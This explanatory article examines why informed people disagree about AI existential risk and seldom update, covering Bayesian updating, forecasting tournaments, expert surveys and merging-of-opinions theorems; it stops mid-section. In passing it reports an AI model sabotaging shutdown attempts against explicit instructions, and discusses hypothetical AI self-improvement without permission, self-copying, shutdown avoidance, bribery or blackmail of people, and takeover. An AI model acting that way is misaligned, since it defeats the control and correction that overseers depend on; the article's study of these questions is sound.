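# Why people rarely change their minds about whether AI alignment matters, and what would be a reason to

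## What does it mean to update on whether AI alignment matters?

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Under the definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the systems must keep doing so "even as they become more capable". Most of the worry is about systems more capable than people, because people can usually catch and fix the mistakes of weaker ones. Some researchers think a failure could end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others who know the same arguments think the chance is negligible, and the two groups' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

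To update is to change a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, in response to evidence or argument. "Alignment matters" combines several claims, so a person can update a lot on one of them and hardly at all on the whole.

### The claims underneath

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers-advice organisation, which has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, breaks its case into five claims. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. The details differ, but the chain runs roughly like this:

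1. Very capable AI will arrive within a relevant time.
2. It may acquire goals its makers did not intend.
3. It could then overpower people.
4. Society will not correct the problem in time.
5. Work done now would help.

A modern AI system could plausibly end up with goals its developers did not intend, because they do not write its goals in directly but train it by rewarding some outputs over others. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a system that learned to win a simple video-game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the coin later appeared off the shortest path, the system veered towards it and sometimes lost. The claim that AI systems might overpower people relies on the further argument that a system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

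Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. His own estimates multiplied to about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to above 10% a year later. But the product alone doesn't show the individual probabilities behind it. Ana and Ben, two invented people, both think catastrophe is unlikely. Each figure below assumes that the premises in the rows above it are true.

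| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives | 90% | 90% |
| It acquires unintended goals | 10% | 80% |
| It could overpower people | 50% | 50% |
| Society fails to correct it in time | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe | about 2% | about 2% |

In a survey, Ana and Ben would appear to agree. Suppose strong evidence then persuades both that advanced systems nearly always acquire unintended goals, and both raise their estimate in that row to 95%. Ana's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 21%. Ben's stays at about 2%, because he expects people to notice and fix the problem. On the forum LessWrong, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm define a crux for a belief as another belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would greatly change your mind about the first. Whether AI acquires unintended goals is therefore a crux for Ana but not for Ben.

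Real critics divide in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" 80,000 Hours discusses, predict that future systems will be tools under human control, so they reject the same step in the argument as Ana. Others expect developers to solve the problem in the course of making AI useful, which is closer to Ben's view. People can disagree about the risk even when they agree about when AI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but put the chance of extinction at 3% and 0.38% respectively.

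The final link, that work done now would help, is odd because people reject it for very different reasons. Some think future systems will differ so much from present ones that today's research will not carry over. Others think the problem is too hard. Someone in the second group may be more worried about AI than anyone at 80,000 Hours and still think alignment research is a poor use of time, perhaps because they would rather nobody built the systems at all.

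### Facts, values and priorities

Ana and Ben disagree about facts, broadly defined to include forecasts and claims about causes. But "alignment doesn't matter" can also express a view about values or priorities, and evidence about the technology bears much less on those.

Carlsmith's last premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a value judgement. A person could accept every earlier premise and still reject this one. 80,000 Hours reports that some people regard AI systems as possible worthy successors to humanity. A more ordinary disagreement is over how much weight to give people who would otherwise have been born. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and how much worse that is than the deaths of everyone now alive depends on this weight.

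Priorities are about what to do with limited money and attention. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out which interventions could lower the risk and how they compare with work on other problems, so a reader could fully accept his estimate and keep working on malaria. 80,000 Hours does make that comparison. It cites a 2025 count of about 1,100 people at organisations devoted to AI safety, guesses that the true figure is a few thousand, and compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 staff at one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. It also holds that even a 1% chance of extinction should be taken very seriously. Two people can both put the chance at 1% and still disagree about whether it is a reason to change career. More evidence about AI might change both their minds, but their disagreement is about priorities rather than that evidence.

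The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) makes a related distinction between disagreeing over what to believe and disagreeing over what to do. Its example is a doctor whose colleagues cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she still has to act, because continuing to deliberate is itself a choice not to operate. A funder with no settled opinion about AI risk is in the same position, because they still have to decide how much to spend on it.

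In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure the sources of public disagreement about AI. They used a set of language models to extract premises from what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, in episodes up to March 2026, and then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that do not merely follow from another disagreement) were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values.

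They compare two well-known guests to explain those percentages. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks it is impossible to control superintelligent AI permanently. The two men agree that human extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one.

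This is decent evidence that the argument is mostly about how the world works, but it has limits. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of informed people. Human reviewers approved nearly all the chains of reasoning they checked, but they checked how premises were extracted, not how disagreements were later sorted into types. Speakers also tend to leave their values unsaid, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises and could easily have inferred too few. Finally, the method is designed to study why people reach a conclusion about risk, so it is of little use for studying priorities, since two people can agree about the risk and still disagree about what to work on.

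Sorting disagreements by type matters because different types need different remedies. Koçak and colleagues expect new evidence to shift forecasts and research to narrow causal disputes, while disputes over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. For example, even a good argument about AI capabilities doesn't address the objection that global poverty should come first.

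### How evidence moves a credence

For disputes over facts, probability theory has an exact account of updating. It needs two more terms. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

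Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the patient is sick, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4. The positive result raises the probability that the patient is sick from 20% to about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

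Suppose the patient had come from a group with one sick person for every 99 healthy ones. The same positive result would give odds of 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A doctor who answers 43% and a doctor who answers 3% may both have read the test correctly and differ only in their priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the general point that once people agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, any remaining dispute about what the data show comes from the probabilities they started with.

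An observation that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds of the claim unchanged, however vivid it is. Yet much of the argument about AI consists of one side presenting something dramatic that the other side also expected.

As evidence accumulates, the posterior odds after one piece become the prior odds for the next, so the likelihood ratios multiply. According to *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the pieces must be independent of one another, given the truth or falsity of the claim. Ten articles that report the same experiment therefore do not count as ten experiments. Likewise, a person who already knows an argument should update very little on hearing it again.

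Bayes' rule fits arguments less neatly than it fits test results. It describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what they know, which no real person has done. So a new argument can justify a change of credence without any new observation, by showing someone an implication they had missed. It is harder to quantify how large that change should be than it is with a test result.

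### Disagreements that go further down

Some disagreements about AI are shallow, meaning that a test would settle them. If two people disagree about whether a particular model can complete a particular programming task, they can have the model try it. A disagreement is foundational when it concerns starting assumptions or standards of evidence, and no observation would settle it early enough to be useful. An AI catastrophe, for example, would settle a good deal, but too late.

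LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement looks close to foundational. LeCun points out that throughout history people have developed countermeasures to each new technology. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure leaves no second chance to develop one. The models in Koçak and colleagues' study classified this as a disagreement about current facts. That seems questionable, because both men could agree on every countermeasure in the historical record and still disagree about whether the record is a guide to a case unlike anything in it.

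Foundational disputes also make it harder to know whom to listen to. Epistemic peers are people who are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a “peer disagreement” mean?*, in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, argues that people can assess an opponent's ability to know something only if both sides agree on what counts as justification.

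### When a credence stays put

An outside observer usually sees only that someone's estimate did not change, and cannot tell from that alone whether the person failed to update or had no new reason to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bub, who believes, out of bias and a poor reading of the evidence, that Japan is a totalitarian state. He then learns that a camera has caught some Japanese police beating protesters, and his confidence doesn't change. His belief is unreasonable, but his response to the news is fine, because the news gave him no reason to doubt it. Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether the person responded well to the latest information.

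The same goes for AI, in both directions. A sceptic reads that a chatbot has made up a legal citation and does not change their mind. If sceptics and worriers both expected chatbots to make things up, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the sceptic has little reason to update. A worried person sees another year pass without catastrophe and stays just as worried. If the worry concerned systems that nobody had yet built, a quiet year is about what both sides predicted. Either person might still hold an indefensible credence, but one would have to show that from their whole body of evidence, because failing to update on this one item does not show it.

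People can fail to update even on evidence they accept. Suppose a sceptic doubts that AI systems will acquire unintended goals, and has said in advance that no system would interfere with its own shutdown unless told to. 80,000 Hours describes tests in which Palisade Research found OpenAI's model o3 sabotaging shutdown attempts, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow them. The sceptic may have good questions about how artificial the test was, which affect the size of the likelihood ratio. But the result was improbable by the sceptic's own account, so if they accept it and don't change their view at all, they need to explain why. A worrier who had forecast disaster by a certain date would owe the same explanation if the date passed without one and their view stayed the same.

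A correct update can be too small to notice. If someone with a credence of 0.1% sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule raises their credence to about 0.3%. Someone who starts at 25% and gives the evidence the same weight goes to 50%. A questionnaire that rounds to whole percentages would record a large change for the second person and none for the first.

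## How far apart are informed people on AI risk, and does long discussion bring them closer?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to estimate the long-run danger to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. Some were experts on one of those dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers gave participants incentives to explain their forecasts, persuade one another and update their forecasts (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

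The two groups were far apart on AI. The median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, about an eightfold gap. For an AI catastrophe, a wider category that includes disasters people survive, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, nearly a sixfold gap. Experts also gave higher numbers than superforecasters for every other extinction risk in the tournament, and part of the gap may be that people who study a danger tend to rate it highly. But the difference was much larger for AI than for the other risks.

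Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger had said the project's most puzzling scientific question was why rational forecasters with a reason to persuade each other did not converge after "months of debate and the exchange of millions of words".

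Experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so different expectations of the near future don't easily explain their disagreement over extinction. In 2022 the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2035, a modest gap compared with the one over extinction. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

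*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects several complaints that the participants may never have properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many of them hadn't really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part on the worried side, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he arrived unprepared to argue with people who thought recent AI was hype, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held that view.

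### Do the unworried just not know the arguments?

People who know the AI safety literature are a little more worried than people who don't, which is the direction we would expect if ignorance of the arguments explained the gap.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

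| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
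| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree with the first three statements and wanted very capable AI sooner. People who saw it as an agent that might escape control tended to agree with the last two and wanted more caution. These tendencies are loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many people also held views from both clusters. Since 77% thought researchers should consider catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

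The survey also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any long-term goal gives an AI reason to avoid shutdown. Only 21% said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that gives about 5%, the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with the other. Some of the differences look bigger as percentages. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

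Field concludes that some doubt about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That could be right, but the correlation would look the same if people read the research because they were already worried. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in it, because believers are the ones who bother to learn it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came through an AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey, and presumably few people apply for such a fellowship unless they already have some worry about AI.

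The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, especially its harder concepts. A doubter could use this to make the reverse argument, that worry about AI comes from not knowing how the systems work, and the evidence for it would be about as good.

About half the sample agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them could not have said much about instrumental convergence. Many had evidently come across the idea, or worked it out themselves, without learning the term.

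Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from selection. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to be confident of any effect, and which passage people had read made little difference. This is a weak test, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey and the reading took under five minutes. Someone who thinks ignorance is the problem would reasonably ask for a test with more reading.

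The sample weakens all of these results, because Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, perhaps disproportionately those interested in safety. Field also cites a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of thousands of machine-learning authors put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Researchers who build these systems evidently disagree among themselves, so the division is not simply between experts and outsiders.

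### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested longer discussion for the Forecasting Research Institute. They ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposed views work together to find out what divides them. They recruited only 22 people so that each could engage deeply.

The skeptic group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the earlier tournament, all of them had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and the organisers or other participants had thought well of their reasoning. The concerned group also had 11 members, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%.

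Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Participants argued on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks each person had a video call with a member of the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

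The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between these two groups is not a good measure of how far apart informed people usually are. They were unlikely to invite anyone whose estimate was between 1% and 10%. The tournament's gaps, which were sixfold to eightfold, are better evidence. The smaller study is useful for testing whether a very wide gap can close when both sides work at it.

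Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. This is a reason for caution, since the funder helped choose the people who would argue for a view it takes seriously. But critics of the tournament had complained that nobody there could make the case for AI risk well, and asking people who care about that case to pick its advocates is a sensible response.

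### Who moved, and why

After eight weeks the forecasts stood roughly where they had started.

| | Skeptic group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but it would still take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move someone from 0.12% to 20%. The skeptics' median went up while their mean went down, so the direction of their move depends on which average is used.

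Some of the gap comes from the strict definition. The groups also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and their medians were 32% and 1%. The skeptics thought a disaster on that scale was much more likely than one that killed everyone, so the two groups differed by a factor of about 30, compared with 250 under the strict definition at the start of the project.

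In a group of 11 people, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The same person held sixth place in the concerned group at the start and at the end, so the group's median fell from 25% to 20% because that person's forecast did. The participant's stated reason was that people had taken the risk more seriously in the previous couple of months than the participant had expected, which had little to do with anything a skeptic had argued.

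The study took place in an unusual period, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments and the public were starting to react. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of the six changes to policy or public attention. One of these three participants made the largest change in the study, from 60% to 30%, and said a shift in public awareness, ending in a public statement by leading figures in the field, had made the world more likely to coordinate to slow down.

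Argument did play some part. One participant came down because the record of our own species driving other human species extinct turned out less bleak than they had thought. Another went from 65% to 55% after discussions on the forum, but hardly because they had become relaxed about AI. They now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without making humanity extinct, and put about 10% on a takeover of that kind. A reader who saw only the lower number would take it for reassurance. (The sixth person gave no reason.)

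Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One more forecast rose only because the first version had a typo, and one did not change. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by someone who had come to worry about a period in which AI systems exert growing control over people without yet being completely superior. Another skeptic raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, then lowered it by more because regulation seemed likely to close off open-source work and slow the technology. A third changed their forecast because of the question's wording. They raised it on realising that a collapse this century followed by extinction in a later one would count, then lowered it on realising how severe the collapse would have to be.

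One skeptic raised their forecast after noticing an inconsistency in their own beliefs. They thought there was perhaps an even chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But a person's credence should already equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so someone who expects their forecast to rise has set it too low. The skeptic's forecast ended at one in a million, a hundred times higher than it began.

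Very little of this looks like one side persuading the other. The study also cannot show how much the discussion contributed, because it had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts over the same two months without taking part. The concerned group's forecasts might have fallen just as much without the discussion.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the project partly to address the complaint that people in the tournament had not taken in each other's arguments. At the end, they asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side, to compare how each group described its own case with how its opponents described it.

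Each group described the other's views mostly accurately. The skeptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed nearly the same points to them. As reasons for concern, both groups listed the speed of recent progress, the technical difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and the incentives that push AI companies to be careless. One skeptic, speaking for the concerned side, also complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

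A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission may be serious, because a person can know each of the other side's points and still miss that the other side treats disaster as the default and survival as the thing that needs explaining.

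Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides thought the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right to me for what a three-item summary can prove, and they accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

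The study is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the skeptics would worry if they only knew the arguments. They read the arguments for weeks, questioned specialists about them and could restate them, yet their median forecast stayed near 0.1%. That also weakens the hopeful reading of Field's survey, that familiarity would lead to concern. But the organisers recruited skeptics who had already taken part in the tournament and were unconvinced afterwards, and people who have rejected an argument once are probably harder to persuade than people hearing it for the first time.

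### Would they agree if they expected the same next few years?

Perhaps the two groups simply had different expectations about the near future. If so, they should disagree about whether some alarming event will happen by 2030, but agree about how dangerous the world would be if it did. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely various events were, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each one happened. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four others.

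In one scenario, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI software, without being asked to, and deploys it without permission. The concerned group's median forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2030, and the skeptics' was 2%. If it did happen, the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 30% and the skeptics put it at 0.21%. The groups nearly agreed on a question about AI coding ability, with the skeptics at 70% and the concerned group at 65%. But their forecasts of catastrophe if that came true were still more than a hundredfold apart, at 0.12% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group.

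No single question did much better. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between the middle pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

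This is partly because people with very low credences must expect their updates to be small on average, however open-minded they are. A skeptic at 0.1%, for example, cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% credence already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers also asked about events one at a time, so we don't know how a skeptic would respond to several alarming ones together.

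The two sides may also have pictured different events. When asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a worried person may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while an unworried person imagines one that only technically meets the definition of resisting. They would then give different answers even if they would respond the same way to the same real incident.

People also seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy attention. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two deadly incidents of increasing size, their median forecast of catastrophe if those incidents happened was 37%. When they had an hour to think about nearly the same question, it was 17%. These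 answers are too unstable to measure exactly how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations for the years to 2030, but the error would have to be very large for those expectations to be the main explanation.

### Is the disagreement about timing?

The groups disagreed less about the longer term. Both gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

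Some skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought the last few important tasks would be hard to automate and would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others expected robots to lag far behind software, and thought an AI would need physical capabilities to gain power over resources. One concerned participant suggested in reply that an AI could act through people by bribing or blackmailing them. The skeptics also put a 20.4% chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not deploying it widely, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

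A participant proposed a further survey, on a wider set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a future in which people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. These were the median chances that AI would bring about at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
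| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of a bad outcome in the concerned group and 30% in the skeptic group, the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise. (The medians for the separate periods don't add up to exactly these totals, which is common with medians.) On this evidence the two groups hold similar views about whether AI will eventually go badly, and differ mostly about when.

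This finding is weaker than it looks because the groups may have had different disasters in mind. The skeptics' medians add up to about 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 and 6.5% for the two kinds of widespread misery. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for extinction and 3% for misery. The survey had no question about extinction alone after 2100. The skeptics' 20% for the later centuries could therefore be mostly extinction, which would make this a disagreement about timing, or mostly widespread misery, in which case the original disagreement remains.

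Even if the two groups agreed about the long-run course of AI, they might still disagree about risk. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

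The sharpest split was among the concerned participants, two of whom would change their estimates in opposite directions if that growth occurred. One put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with the growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that AI capable of transforming the economy would probably be capable of ending the world. Another put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. The definition of growth excluded production by AI outside human control, so this participant thought growth on that scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

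Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of this disagreement comes from deeper differences over what counts as good evidence about the future. But some skeptics who gave low forecasts still took the problem seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high.

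## How can people see the same evidence and stay apart?

Bayes' rule determines how much people should change a credence in response to evidence, but not what credence they should start with. So two people can follow the rule perfectly, see the same evidence, and still disagree widely.

Cora and Dan, two more invented people, start with the median estimates of the two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Cora puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and Dan puts it at 25%. They then come across evidence that both consider ten times as likely if the catastrophe is going to happen as if it isn't.

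Cora's prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 999, or about 1%. Dan's prior odds are 1 to 3, so his new odds are 10 to 3, or about 77%. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 25 percentage points to 76, although they agreed on how strong the evidence was and neither made a mistake. Dan's odds were 333 times Cora's before the evidence and still are, and that ratio will hold as long as both multiply their odds by the same number.

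If further independent evidence of the same strength keeps arriving, the gap in percentage points grows for a while and then shrinks.

| Pieces of evidence | Cora | Dan | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 |

To reach 50%, Cora needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 999, while Dan needs only 3. One decent study could be enough for Dan, but Cora would need three very good, independent ones.

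Reassuring evidence can almost close the gap. If Cora and Dan see something ten times more likely when the risk is not real, Dan falls to about 3% and Cora to 0.01%. Rosenberg and colleagues' study found a similar asymmetry when it asked whether METR would find dangerous abilities in AI models by 2030. The middle pair of participants were 22.7 points apart. A positive finding would have widened that gap to 30.3 points, and no such finding would have narrowed it to 19.2. The researchers expected most of the agreement from this question to come from worried people becoming a little less worried if METR found no such abilities.

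### What it takes for opinions to merge

The last row of the table suggests that Cora and Dan would eventually agree if they saw enough evidence. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however different their priors were. This standard version assumes that both know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, as Cora and Dan did.

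David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Both people must see the same growing body of evidence, and that evidence must eventually settle every question they have credences about. Neither can give zero probability to something the other thinks could happen. Under these conditions, each person is certain (assigns a probability of 1) that the largest difference between their credences on any question will shrink towards zero. Unlike Robert Aumann's better-known theorem about people who learn each other's opinions, this one doesn't require them to start from the same prior.

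The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes, and it can be slow even with coin flips, which are close to ideal evidence because they are easy to produce, independent and easy to interpret. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads on about 11% of flips and the other on about 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. But their probabilities for some claims about the whole future run of flips still differ by 23 points, down from 99 at the start. That difference shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, and on QuantEcon's approximation it would take nearly 14,000 flips to bring it down to 5 points.

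Agreement about what is possible matters because evidence can never change a credence of exactly zero. Odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still 0 to 1. A credence of 100% can't change either. But even a very small credence can rise. One skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a forecast of one in a billion, and nine independent pieces of evidence like Cora's would bring that person to even odds. Few people would write down a zero if asked, but someone who dismisses every scenario as science fiction and cannot name an observation that would raise their estimate is reasoning as if their credence were zero.

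Nielsen and Stewart also worked out what happens when two people only partly agree about what is possible. Suppose Dan puts 90% of his probability on possibilities that Cora also allows, and 10% on possibilities that she rules out and that no finite amount of evidence could establish. Dan should then expect a 90% chance that they will eventually agree about everything and a 10% chance that they will end up as far apart as two people can be. He should give zero probability to a mild, permanent disagreement.

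That result still assumes evidence that eventually settles every question. The actual evidence about AI risk consists of things like test results and economic statistics, and people need some view of what these mean before they can use them to judge the risk.

### Small doubts about what the evidence means

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines what happens when people are slightly unsure how to read the evidence. In one example, a university president is deciding on a promotion, and the head of department has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress her, and five would impress her more. But if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had been told about the journal. Before she saw the list, that doubt was too small to affect her judgement.

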